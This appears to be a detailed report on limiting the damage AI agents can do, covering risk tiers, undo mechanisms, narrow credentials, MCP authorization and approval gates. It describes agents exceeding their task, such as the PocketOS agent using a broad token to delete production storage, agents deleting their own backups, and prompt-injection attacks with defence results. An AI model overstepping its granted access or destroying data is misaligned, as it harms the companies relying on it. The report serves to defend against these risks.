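Take an invented company, purely as an illustration, in which twelve people sell and repair coffee machines through a website. It decides that a loss is serious if it exceeds $5,000, stops the company from taking orders for a day, or exposes many customers' personal details. Its agent can perform eight operations:

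| Operation | A plausible bad call | What remains after repair | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the weather | Wrong town | Nothing of note | 0 |
| Read a calendar | Reads a private appointment | The agent holds private data | 1 |
| Edit a customer record that keeps its history | Overwrites the right phone number | A minute's work | 1 |
| Draft an email | Wrong price in the draft | Nothing, once someone deletes it | 1 |
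| Send an email to a customer | Wrong price in the email | An annoyed customer, perhaps a discount | 2 |
| Deploy to production | The order page stops working | An hour's lost orders | 2 |
| Delete production storage | Erases all orders and customer records | Months of lost data | 3 |
| Pay a new supplier | Sends $8,000 to a fraudster | Most or all of the money | 3 |

The weather lookup stays in Tier 0 only if the agent sends just the name of a town, because a customer's full address would reveal private information. The calendar is in Tier 1 even though reading it changes nothing, because the agent could later pass on what it read.

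The record edit is easy to undo only because the customer database keeps earlier versions. If it kept only the latest one, staff would have to find the old phone number elsewhere or ask the customer. A draft is in Tier 1 as long as it stays in the drafts folder, where no customer can see it.

The tiers place a sent email below a deletion, which may seem odd because nobody can undo a sent email. Waghmare and Sufi put any message deliberately sent to outsiders in the highest of their five classes. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades attacks on agents from 0 to 6 and also ranks an effect on another party above the permanent loss of the user's own data. Both rankings are defensible for their purposes, but a company that used them to assign controls would guard an emailed delivery update at least as closely as its order database.

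The top tier would also become crowded if irreversibility alone were enough to qualify. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, judged that 203 had any effect, and put 115 of those (57%) in the irreversible class. They stress that reversibility does not replace a judgment of severity, which Tier 3 adds by requiring serious harm. Sending an email with one wrong price is irreversible but minor, whereas sending one with the whole customer list attached would be in Tier 3.

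The deployment is in Tier 2 because the company can switch back to the previous version of its website, although it can't recover the orders it lost in the meantime. This assumes that a deployment replaces only the website's code. If it also changed the database, a bad deployment could destroy records, and it would belong in Tier 3. Dayos puts production deployments in its top tier, which is off limits to its agent. That may be right for Dayos, since its software runs on top of its customers' accounting and personnel systems.

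Deleting production storage is in Tier 3 because this company, like PocketOS, keeps its recent backups in the same place as the data. Keeping them elsewhere would lower the tier. The payment is in Tier 3 because the supplier is new, and the bank details may belong to a thief. If the agent overpays a long-standing supplier, the company can settle the difference on the next invoice.

The example also shows why a whole product should not have a single tier. The mail connection can draft messages (Tier 1) and send them (Tier 2), and with Gmail's widest scope it could also permanently delete the mailbox (Tier 3). The hosting connection can both deploy and delete. Even one operation can span tiers, because its effect depends on its inputs. *Do I Need the Cloud?* gives the example of a bulk delete, which is far more dangerous without a filter than with one. If the software can inspect the inputs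 before a call runs, the company can rate the filtered and unfiltered versions separately. Otherwise, the operation should take the tier of its most dangerous version.

### Many small changes at speed

Suppose the coffee company's agent misreads a spreadsheet and puts wrong phone numbers in 5,000 customer records. Each edit is in Tier 1 because the record keeps its history and a person can reverse the mistake in two minutes. Reversing all 5,000 by hand would take 167 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. Restoring the database from last night's copy would be quicker, but it would erase every legitimate change staff had made since then.

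IMDA warns that agents can act too fast for anyone to stop an error before it does harm. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scoring system for companies' own agents, rates harm that builds up over many actions separately from reversibility, so it doesn't treat 5,000 edits as one edit. In a four-tier system, the simplest approach is to rate the whole batch rather than each edit. The company could keep up to 20 record edits an hour in Tier 1 and treat anything above that as Tier 2. The right limit depends on how many records the staff could easily repair by hand.

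### When nobody knows the likelihood

Few companies have reliable figures for how often an agent will pay the wrong supplier. IMDA's factors can help them judge which of two agents is more likely to fail, but they don't produce a probability. The steps above avoid this problem by assuming the bad call happens and rating its consequences.

A company can still use a break-even calculation to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. If a check costs c and prevents an unrecovered loss L, it pays for itself when the probability of a bad call exceeds c/L. For example, if checking an $8,000 payment takes $2 worth of someone's time, the check is worthwhile when more than one payment in 4,000 would go wrong. If the reviewer catches only half of the bad payments, the threshold doubles to one in 2,000.

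So the company only needs to decide whether it is confident that the probability is below the threshold. By a standard rule of thumb, after n payments without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n (at 95% confidence). A thousand clean payments are therefore compatible with three errors per thousand, well above the threshold of one in 4,000. The company would need about 12,000 clean payments to rule out an error rate above that threshold.

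Even then, the figure would cover only ordinary mistakes. An attacker who plants instructions in an invoice is trying to cause the rare failure and can keep trying, so past error rates are a poor guide to the likelihood of a successful attack. A low estimate of likelihood should therefore not move an operation to a lower tier.

### A rare catastrophe behind a good average

An operation's tier should reflect its worst plausible result rather than its average loss, following the same logic as the high water mark. Suppose two operations each run 10,000 times, and one wastes $20 every time while the other loses $200,000 once and nothing otherwise. Both lose $20 per run on average, but staff would notice the first problem within days and stop it. The $200,000 loss would come without warning, and a twelve-person company might not survive it.

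A falling attack success rate does not guarantee that the worst outcomes are becoming rarer. In an experiment, Owiredu-Ashley planted malicious instructions in material that agents would read, then tested a defence that marks such material as untrusted. With GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, the share of successful attacks fell from 48% to 40%. But the number of runs that reached the two worst levels, which cover giving someone new access and chains of increasingly harmful actions, rose from one to three. With about 50 runs in each condition, that rise could easily be chance.

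Rating by the worst case can put everything in Tier 3, because with enough coincidences even a calendar entry could bring down a company. The worst case therefore has to be plausible. Each step leading to it must be something that the credential permits or that a known person or system would do in response. The map of the connection's reach helps to check those steps.

Raters will still disagree. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tool ratings in *Can You Undo It?* with an AI model's help, 75 matched the original class, 67 were higher and six were lower. Waghmare and Sufi do not treat the match rate as a measure of accuracy, because some of the AI model's suggestions were mistaken and other differences came from the assumptions behind a rating, such as whether an outsider might see a change and who could reverse it. Recording those assumptions next to each tier lets the next reviewer check them.

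## When can an action be made reversible?

An operation's tier depends partly on how its tool works, so changing the tool can lower the tier. For example, if an agent's deletions take effect only after two days and staff are alerted to each one, they can cancel a bad deletion during that time instead of having to approve every deletion in advance. The delay also gives staff a chance to catch bad deletions that a reviewer would have approved without reading.

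### Railway's delay

Customers' automated scripts had relied on Railway's API deleting things immediately. Abdelwahab writes that, within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway still extended the dashboard's 48-hour window to all API deletions. It also began delaying the deletion of backups. With these changes, PocketOS could have restored its volume as soon as it noticed the loss, without waiting for Railway to find an off-site copy.

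Abdelwahab recommends making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast, with the point of no return as far as possible from a single click. An agent can restart a service or edit a draft at once, and only actions that someone might need to cancel have to wait. A deletion still becomes permanent if nobody cancels it within 48 hours, and the customer's service may be down until someone does, so Abdelwahab's claim that the same problem can't happen again is too strong.

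Delaying deletion is a problem when a company needs data gone immediately, as with a file of leaked passwords. The tool can offer immediate deletion as a separate operation that stays in Tier 3, and the agent's credential need not permit it.

### What each mechanism restores

Delayed deletion is one of six common ways to make an action easier to undo:

| Mechanism | What it restores | What it does not restore |
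|---|---|---|
| Delayed deletion | The data, until the delay ends | Business lost while the data was missing |
| Drafts and delayed sending | Everything, if someone cancels before the message leaves | Anything after it leaves |
| Staged changes | Everything, if the reviewer discards the change | Damage from a bad change that the reviewer accepts |
| Version history | Earlier versions of a file or record | Changes that the history did not record |
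| Snapshots | The whole system as it was at one moment | Work done since that moment |
| Compensating actions, such as refunds | Roughly the earlier position | Fees, delays and what other people did in the meantime |

Drafts and delayed sending work by keeping the effect inside the company for longer. In *Cordon* (2026), a design for agents that use tools, software can roll back local changes, but effects on outsiders must be delayed, audited or compensated for. A ten-minute hold on outgoing email is useful only if someone checks the outbox during that time.

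With staged changes, the tool collects proposed changes and lists how they differ from the current state. On Railway, nothing takes effect until the user deploys it, and the user can discard individual changes. The user still has to approve the changes, but one review can cover a whole batch. The list is also better evidence than the agent's own summary because software computes it from the actual changes. However, it may not show how much a change matters, since "Remove database" is one line whether the database is empty or holds every order.

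Version history may not record every change. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a programming agent whose undo log covers only file changes made through its own tools. A script the agent runs could change other files without leaving an entry, so OpenDev also saves the project's state in a separate Git repository at every step that modifies files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) proposes a file system that takes a snapshot after each command and keeps the abandoned versions after a rollback, so the user can see what went wrong and reverse the rollback if it was a mistake.

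Restoring a snapshot can erase a colleague's later work. Waghmare and Sufi found this problem with files and a similar one in a database. After an agent's tool created a table, they added a row to simulate someone else's work, then undid the agent's action by deleting the table. This also deleted the new row, but the database looked the same as before the agent started, so a before-and-after comparison would not have revealed the loss. A safer tool checks for later changes before undoing an action and asks a person if it finds any. Snapshots should also be stored where the agent's credential cannot delete them, unlike PocketOS's recent backups.

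Compensating actions come from an older database technique called sagas. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga splits a long job into small transactions and pairs each with an operation that can undo its effects. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) stresses that the compensation is a separate operation, which needs its own permissions and can fail. It may also leave some consequences in place. For example, a customer who is refunded a week after a mistaken $900 charge may already have paid an overdraft fee.

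*NaSh* (2025) notes that some cloud services can undo an action but not the payment for it. It proposes that every call return instructions for undoing it and any deadline for doing so, so that an agent or its user would know how long they had. If one call sets off several others, the earliest deadline would apply to all of them.

The same undo command can also work in one setting and fail in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Chromium (the basis of Google Chrome) and Firefox recovered the text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered text from an editor with formatting. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command does not justify letting an agent act alone. A company should test the recovery on its own system before lowering an operation's tier.

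### How much a 48-hour window is worth

Suppose the coffee company from the earlier example moves its database to a host with a 48-hour window. Permanently losing its orders and customer records would cost $200,000, and staff would notice 95% of mistaken deletions in time. For each mistaken deletion:

expected unrecovered loss = share missed × permanent loss + cost of the outage

The share missed is 5%, so the expected loss is $10,000 plus the cost of the outage. Without the window it would be the full $200,000 plus the outage. The saving depends almost entirely on whether anyone is watching:

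| Situation (invented figures) | Noticed in time | Expected loss, before the outage |
|---|---|---|
| An alert goes to someone on call | 99% | $2,000 |
| Staff are at work | 95% | $10,000 |
| Someone may check over the weekend | 50% | $100,000 |
| Nobody is watching | 0% | $200,000 |

A window that opens at 6 p.m. on Friday closes at 6 p.m. on Sunday, so a company that is closed at weekends could miss it. The chance of noticing also depends on what the agent deleted. Staff will soon notice a missing order database because the website will stop working, but they might not miss old tax records until an audit. An alert about the deletion request itself covers both cases, provided it goes to a person and not to a mailbox that the agent manages.

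The calculation also assumes that recovery always works. If one attempt in ten fails, the company recovers its data in only 85.5% of cases (95% × 90%), and the expected loss rises to $29,000.

A 95% chance of noticing is not enough to move the deletion out of Tier 3, because although the average loss is $10,000, there is still a one-in-twenty chance of losing $200,000. The deletion moves to Tier 2 only when it is implausible that everyone will miss the window. The company could achieve this by sending the alert to two people and choosing a window longer than its longest holiday. It would also need to restore the data within a day, since it counts a full day without orders as a serious loss. The remaining harm would be a few hours of lost orders, much like the harm from a bad deployment.

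### Research on undo for agents

Undo is still uncommon in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and undoing effects on outside systems was even rarer.

GoEx, an early system from researchers at UC Berkeley and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, runs an action and then lets the user keep or reverse it. The reason, according to *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), is that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to check the code beforehand. To reverse a call to a web service, GoEx looks up the opposite call in a table, or asks the model to write one if the table has none.

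GoEx offers two ways to undo a database change. The model can write a command that reverses the change, but that command may be wrong. Alternatively, GoEx can leave the transaction unfinished until the user accepts it, which guarantees a clean rollback but can keep other users waiting. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending email, GoEx instead limits what the agent may do. Patil and colleagues did not report how often recovery succeeded.

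Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built STRATUS, a set of agents that repair faults in cloud systems. STRATUS refuses any action it cannot undo, and it makes some destructive actions recoverable, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. If a repair fails, STRATUS reverses its changes, newest first, and tries a different repair.

Using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, STRATUS solved nine of 13 test problems (69%) when it undid failed attempts before retrying. It solved three when it retried without undoing them, and two with a single attempt. The sample is small, but the results suggest that retrying helps much more after undoing the failed attempt. The design assumes that nobody else changes the system during a repair, which is hard to ensure in a busy company.

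*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saved the agent's files and conversation at each step, so the agent could return to an earlier point with a note about what had gone wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 62.2% to 87.8%. In a harder test on 50 runs that were already stuck, agents that continued from that point rescued 8% of the runs, while agents that could rewind rescued 30%.

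Rewinding the conversation without restoring the files cut the success rate to 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding. The results also depended on feedback from the test program, which described the first unmet requirement whenever an agent submitted its work. A company's agent often gets no such feedback. AgentRewind restores only files in the working folder, so it cannot undo calls to outside services.

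Recovering from a failed connection is a different problem from recovering from a bad decision. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when an outside service carries out a request but the confirmation gets lost. Two small open models succeeded in 83.5% of runs without this fault. When it occurred in tasks they could otherwise complete, they recovered only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an effect, such as a charge or a message, in 53% of runs.

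Changing the services worked much better. In a later test with two commercially hosted models, Sah and colleagues attached an identifier to each request so that a service could recognise a repeat. Recovery was 33% when only some services supported this and 97% when all of them did. This is good evidence for fixing the tool instead of waiting for a better model. But recognising repeats only prevents a second payment, not a first payment to the wrong supplier. It also failed completely in a separate test where the fault occurred partway through a multi-step change.

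*POLAR* shows that refusing every action without an undo can lower task performance. POLAR blocks a call unless it can find a sufficiently reliable series of steps to reverse it. In simulated customer service with six models in three industries, this raised the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and industry. Stronger models often did worse with POLAR, and one model's retail score fell from 0.38 to 0.17. The scores do not measure how much harm POLAR prevented, so they cannot show whether blocking these calls was worthwhile overall. They suggest, however, that adding an undo to a useful tool is better than banning the tool for lacking one.

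### Where undo stops working

None of these mechanisms can undo a disclosure once the information has left. A payment is also hard to reverse once sent, although a bank or an honest recipient may return the money. The security company Rubrik sells a "rewind" feature that restores files and databases from snapshots, but its manager for AI, Devvret Rishi, warns in IT Brew's *how reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) that bank transfers and actions outside a company's control are harder to undo. A company can still hold a payment to a new supplier for a day before sending it, so that staff can check the bank details.

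Physical effects often outlast a correction in the software. If the coffee company's agent sends a technician to the wrong café, it can book another visit but cannot recover the lost afternoon. An agent that unlocks a shop door by mistake can lock it again, but that won't return anything stolen while it was open. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to physical state in the second-highest of their five classes, among actions that are hard to recover from.

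Undo also fails if the agent can remove it. If the agent's credential can empty the trash, delete the snapshots or shorten the waiting period, the agent can bypass a 48-hour delay with one extra call. It might well make that call, since Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and can make things worse while trying to fix it. ASD's ACSC recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it, and backups should have the same protection. Permanently deleting backups and changing how long the host keeps them should therefore stay in Tier 3, even after ordinary deletion moves to Tier 2.

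## Which connections need their own narrow credentials?

An agent cannot delete its own backups if its credential does not permit it, but no company has time to create a separate credential for every operation. A connection needs a narrower credential when the one it would otherwise use permits something in a higher tier than the job requires. For example, an agent that edits customer records (Tier 1) should not hold a token that can also delete the database (Tier 3). If the wider credential permits nothing in a higher tier, narrowing it achieves little.

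### Six ways to narrow a credential

For the coffee company, the options look like this:

| What to limit | Wide credential | Narrow credential |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Reads, edits and deletes customer records | Reads and edits them |
| Resources | Opens every calendar in the company | Opens the repair team's calendar |
| Environment | Works on the test site and the live site | Works on the test site |
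| Recipient or amount | Pays anyone any sum | Pays one supplier up to $500 |
| Lifetime | Works until someone cancels it | Expires after an hour |
| Identity | Belongs to the company's owner | Belongs to the agent |

Recipient and amount are often the hardest to limit. Many services issue tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. An ordinary OAuth scope such as "email.send" does not specify who may receive the email, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can attach the details of a particular transaction, but someone still has to turn a request such as "triage these tickets" into limits that software can check.

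An agent that logs in as its owner can do everything the owner can. Microsoft (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a stated purpose. The company can then switch off the agent without locking out an employee. According to Microsoft's documentation, its login management system, Entra, prevents even administrators from granting agents many of the most powerful permissions.

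### How an agent gets a short-lived token

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current MCP rules for servers that an agent reaches over the web. Authorization is optional even for these servers. A server running on the user's own machine takes its credentials from that machine's settings, so the protection described below doesn't apply to it.

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes a desktop assistant whose user asks for a board presentation from the company's file store, which the assistant has never used before.

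1. The assistant sends its request without a token. The file store refuses it with the error code 401 and returns the address of a document about access. It should also name the scope the assistant needs, such as "files:read".
2. The assistant reads the document to find out which authorization server issues tokens for the file store. This server may belong to a different company.
3. The assistant identifies itself and opens a page in the user's browser. Its request names both the file store and the scope. The user logs in and approves.
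4. The authorization server sends back a code, which the assistant exchanges for a token. The exchange also requires a secret that the assistant generated beforehand, so a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it alone.
5. The assistant repeats its original request with the token. The file store checks that the token is valid, covers reading and was meant for this file store, then returns the presentation.

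The last check stops a dishonest server from reusing a token elsewhere. For the same reason, MCP forbids a server from passing a user's token to another service. If the file store needs data from a separate storage company, it must get its own token.

Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends, but does not require, short-lived access tokens to limit the damage from a leak. Long tasks can outlast these tokens, so the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the assistant can exchange for new access tokens. A thief who steals the refresh token can do the same, so short lifetimes limit the damage only if the refresh token is not stolen.

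### Asking for more permission when a task needs it

Suppose the user now asks the assistant to correct a typo in the presentation. The token covers only reading, so the assistant has to ask for more, a process called step-up authorization:

1. The assistant tries to save the corrected file. The file store refuses with the error code 403, the reason "insufficient_scope" and the name of the missing scope, "files:write".
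2. The assistant adds this scope to those it already has and asks the authorization server for a token that covers both. The user sees the new request and can refuse it.
3. If the user approves, the assistant tries again with the new token. After a few failures it should give up.

Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced this way of requesting scopes in November 2025. It suits agents because nobody has to predict every permission a task will need. Dissanayaka adds that each request for more access becomes a separate event that someone can audit.

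A weakness of this design is that permissions accumulate. An application should keep its earlier scopes when it asks for a new one, so that it doesn't lose existing access. After a day of varied tasks, its token may be as broad as the one the process was meant to avoid. A company can limit this by starting each task with a fresh, minimal token and keeping Tier 3 permissions out of the accumulating set.

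A poorly configured server can also lead an application to obtain a broad token at the first connection. If the server rejects a request without specifying the required scope, the application requests every scope the server lists. That list should contain only the minimum for basic use, but Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* identifies listing every possible scope as a common mistake. An application can therefore follow the rules and still request every possible scope.

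Not all applications make it easy to add permissions when they are needed (step-up) either. In the bug report *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (February 2026), a user of the programming tool Cursor could not add a missing permission during a session and had to log out and start again. That obstacle gives users a good reason to grant every permission at the start.

### Railway's four levels

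PocketOS's token shows how much the setup process matters. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access at Railway:

- An account token opens everything in the user's account, across every workspace the user belongs to.
- A workspace token opens a single workspace, which suits a team's automated scripts.
- A project token opens one project and can be limited to one environment within it.
- OAuth gives an outside application only the permissions that a user has explicitly granted.

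The easiest route through setup produced a broad token. A developer who wants to add a web domain has no immediate reason to look for a narrower one, because the broad token works on the first attempt. The extra permissions become noticeable only when something misuses them. Providers can best fix this by making the narrowest token the default and requiring extra steps to get a wider one. Railway has promised to make the choice clearer.

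A project token might not have protected PocketOS, however. A token limited to staging should have failed on a production volume, but PocketOS's token was for managing domains. If those domains belonged to the live site, the token would have needed access to production, where the volume was. Limiting a token to one environment therefore doesn't replace limiting the operations it can perform. A developer can check a new token by using it to attempt a forbidden operation on a test resource.

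### The Salesloft Drift theft

A broad token can cause harm if attackers steal it, even when the agent makes no mistake. Customers of Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, had connected it to systems such as Salesforce, where they keep customer records. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and stole the OAuth tokens for its customers' connections.

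Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that from 8 August to at least 18 August, the attackers used those tokens to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce accepted the tokens as valid, so the attackers did not need to trick a model or break into each customer's account.

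Paganini (2025) writes in *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* that the attackers also took credentials from the stolen data, including keys to Amazon's cloud services. According to Wiz, a security company, they used stolen tokens on 9 August to open a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes connected to Drift.

Short-lived access tokens alone would probably not have stopped this, because the attackers stole refresh tokens as well. Narrower permissions would have helped more. A thief can take far less data with a token that can look up one customer at a time than with one that can export every record. Reading a single record is a Tier 1 operation, while exporting the whole customer list to an outsider is Tier 3.

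Google advised affected organisations to revoke and replace the credentials for every application connected to Drift. *Security Best Practices* warns that revoking one broad token interrupts every task that depends on it. A company may therefore hesitate to revoke the token if it isn't sure the token was stolen. With separate credentials, it can cut off the suspect connection and keep the others running.

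### Five levels of least privilege

A token limits what an agent could ever do with a connection, but a single task usually needs much less. Surapani and colleagues divide least privilege into five levels. Suppose the coffee company's agent has to email a customer, Dana, the date of her repair:

1. At the level of the tool inventory, the agent sees only the tools that the task might need. It gets the calendar and email tools but no payment tool.
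2. At the level of the invocation, software checks whether the current step needs this call. It refuses to send an email before the agent has looked up the date.
3. At the level of the arguments, software checks the inputs. The email may go only to the address in Dana's customer record.
4. At the level of the data, the tool returns no more than necessary. The calendar supplies Dana's appointment without the names of the day's other customers.
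5. At the level of delegation, a second agent gets only the permissions for its part. If the first agent hands over the calendar lookup, the helper can read the calendar but cannot send email.

Scopes can handle part of this, such as keeping the helper from sending email. They rarely cover the second level, because whether a call is necessary depends on what the agent has already done. Checking that requires software that inspects each call before it runs. Surapani and colleagues want researchers to judge such software by how often it refuses legitimate calls and how much work it gives users, as well as by how many attacks it blocks.

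### Software that narrows permissions automatically

Progent, a system from 2025, mainly controls the arguments passed to tools. Its rules specify which tools an agent may call and with what inputs. It checks every call against these rules and, depending on the rule, allows the call, blocks it or substitutes an alternative. A person or program still has to supply good rules, and the more recent systems are designed to reduce that work.

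*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a method that hides a risky tool from an agent until the tool is on the shortest safe route to the goal and a trusted step has established a required fact, such as the recipient's identity. An agent that only has to summarise an email never sees the send tool, so instructions planted in the email cannot make it call that tool.

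The tests of this "risk-aware gating" used 182 tasks with simulated calendar, email and file tools. The first test used a simple program that follows any planted instruction if the tool it calls for is available. With all the tools available, every attack succeeded. A filter that considered only whether a tool was useful reduced the attack success rate to 25%, and risk-aware gating reduced it to zero. The program completed every task in all three cases. With seven commercially hosted models, attacks again succeeded 25% of the time with the simpler filter and never with gating, and the models completed every task that required permission.

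The zero partly reflects the test's design, in which an agent cannot call a hidden tool. Gating does not stop an attacker who waits until the send tool appears and then changes the address, or one who can forge the confirmation. When Iyer and Babu gave too little weight to avoiding risky tools, the software chose shortcuts that it then blocked. This stopped half of the tasks that required permission, and overall success fell to 89%.

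*PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests which tools a task needs by running the task in a simulated environment, then resetting the environment and running the task again with some of the tools removed. The results are used to train a model that predicts which sets of tools are sufficient. PRISM then groups similar tasks into a few roles, each with its own short list of tools, and searches for lists that leave an attacker few dangerous options.

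Usage records can be a poor guide to which permissions an agent needs. In one example, an agent with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. In 31% of the runs with full access, it used the terminal, which can run any command, so a count of past use would have made the terminal look necessary. But removing it made no real difference, because the agent read a copy of the logs in cloud storage instead. When PRISM removed the tool for reading that storage, success fell from 93% to 5%.

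Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks from three public benchmarks and compared it with full access and Progent:

| Measure | Full access | Progent | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of tools available | 45.7 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| Tasks completed | 79.4% | 76.3% | 78.2% |
| High-risk tools within an attacker's reach | 100% | 33.8% | 15.9% |
| Attacks that led to a high-risk action | 58.2% | 20.5% | 6.1% |

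The last row comes from 486 prompt injection cases in one of the benchmarks. PRISM greatly improved security, and its loss of 1.2 percentage points in task success is small enough to be chance. In the 6.8% of sessions where the task's role was unclear, PRISM granted only the tools that the two most likely roles shared and prompted the user about the rest.

These figures need some caution because all the tasks were simulated and the models were older ones such as GPT-4o. Luo and colleagues also wrote Progent's rules themselves, and better rules might have improved its results. The third row also counts tools without weighing the harm each could do, so a fall from 100% to 15.9% does not mean that expected damage fell by 84%. The worst case is unchanged if the remaining 15.9% includes the tool that erases the customer database.

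Risk-aware gating and PRISM control which tools the agent can call, but they don't narrow the credential. Both rely on the agent having no other route, and the token that PocketOS's agent found gave it one. These systems are useful additions to a narrow credential, but poor replacements for one if the agent can write its own requests.

### The eight operations

Comparing tiers gives the coffee company these answers:

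| Operation | Tier | Own narrow credential? | What it should permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the weather | 0 | No | A shared key is fine if it opens nothing else |
| Read a calendar | 1 | Yes | Reading the calendars the agent needs |
| Edit a customer record | 1 | Yes | Viewing and editing single records, with no export or deletion |
| Draft an email | 1 | Yes, if the provider offers one | Creating drafts but not sending them |
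| Send an email to a customer | 2 | Yes | Sending, with no power to delete mail |
| Deploy to production | 2 | Yes | Deploying the website, with no access to storage |
| Delete production storage | 3 | Yes, for one use only | Deleting one named volume within a few minutes |
| Pay a new supplier | 3 | Yes, for one use only | Paying one amount to one account |

A dedicated credential for the weather lookup would protect almost nothing, because anyone can read the same forecast without one. If creating and maintaining it takes $50 worth of someone's time, and a thief with the shared key could run up $20 in usage charges, the precaution would cost more than the loss even if theft were certain. Spending the same $50 to restrict a token that could erase $200,000 worth of data is worthwhile if the chance of preventing that loss is above one in 4,000. The weather lookup needs its own credential only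 if the shared key also gives access to something else, such as a cloud account with paid services or stored files.

Tier 1 operations need narrow credentials mainly because a wider token would also allow more harmful actions. If a calendar token can also cancel appointments, a misled agent could leave customers waiting for a technician. The token for customer records should not permit bulk export, because anyone who stole it could copy the records in bulk, as happened in the Drift theft.

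An agent that answers customers by email needs to read and send messages. Separate tokens for reading and sending would limit the damage if one leaked, but a hijacked agent could still use both.

For the two Tier 3 operations, the agent should have no standing credential. The company's software can issue a temporary credential when a specific deletion or payment is due and someone has approved it. Surapani and colleagues call this just-in-time provisioning. They recommend one identity that only proves which agent is asking, and a separate short-lived permission for the action itself, so that someone who steals the identity can't use it to make a payment.

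### When a service offers only coarse scopes

Setting up narrow credentials takes work, and many services do not offer the scopes that the table calls for. For example, none of Railway's tokens for a company's own scripts is described as covering deployment alone. Strict rules can also backfire. Surapani and colleagues warn that burdensome procedures drive people to set up agents without telling anyone, often with shared keys, and a hidden agent with full access is worse than a registered one with slightly too much.

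Comparing tiers keeps the work manageable because it allows harmless extra access. If a token for the repair team's calendar also opens the public holiday calendar, nobody needs to fix it. MCP's guidance makes a similar compromise by recommending that servers request related scopes together to interrupt users less. This is reasonable if the scopes are all in the same tier. If a server bundles reading files with deleting them, the agent gets a much more dangerous token just to save the user one click.

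If the provider's narrowest token is still too broad, a company can put a small program between the agent and the service. The program holds the broad token and accepts only a few fixed requests, such as "add this web domain". The agent never sees the token, and a request to delete a volume fails because the program has no such function. This works only if the agent cannot read the program's files, so the program should run on a separate machine or under a separate account.

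Such a program needs maintenance, and its token remains as broad as before, so an attacker who breaks into the program gets all the access the token grants. The program can also miss side effects inside the service, such as when deleting a volume also deletes its backups.

A separate account is often simpler than a narrow credential. If the coffee company keeps its test site in a Railway account that has no access to the production workspace, even an account token from that account cannot reach the live database. The agent can likewise have its own mailbox instead of a token for the owner's. If neither a narrow credential nor a separate account is practical for a Tier 3 operation, the company should keep the credential away from the agent and have an employee do it.

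## Which actions should wait for approval?

Once an agent has a credential for sending email, the mail provider delivers whatever the agent sends. An approval gate is the last chance to stop a bad message, and its value depends on how often the reviewer notices a problem. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, people noticed problems about one time in seven.

### What people catch

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They used Claude Code in an environment built for the study and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured.

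Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic also tested the same commands on auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers caught the command about 17% of the time when they saw it early in a session, but about 5% of the time once they had answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

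Anthropic's counts also show how far the two kinds of reviewer overlap:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

In this study, testers rarely caught commands that auto mode missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the two tended to miss the same ones.

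Claude Code's ordinary users reject 3% of single permission prompts but 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before starting. The higher rate for plans suggests that people read them and think about them, though a user may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. Users aren't necessarily careless with single prompts, since most are probably for safe commands that deserve approval.

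Anthropic also used the 0-to-10 harm scale described earlier to rate real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did serious harm (7 or higher) that the user had not explicitly asked for. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%.

### How far to trust these figures

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to justify making auto mode the default, which is a good reason to want an independent repeat. But the gap between the testers and auto mode is very large. With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. Even if real developers caught three times as many of the commands as the testers did, they would catch 41%, less than half of auto mode's share.

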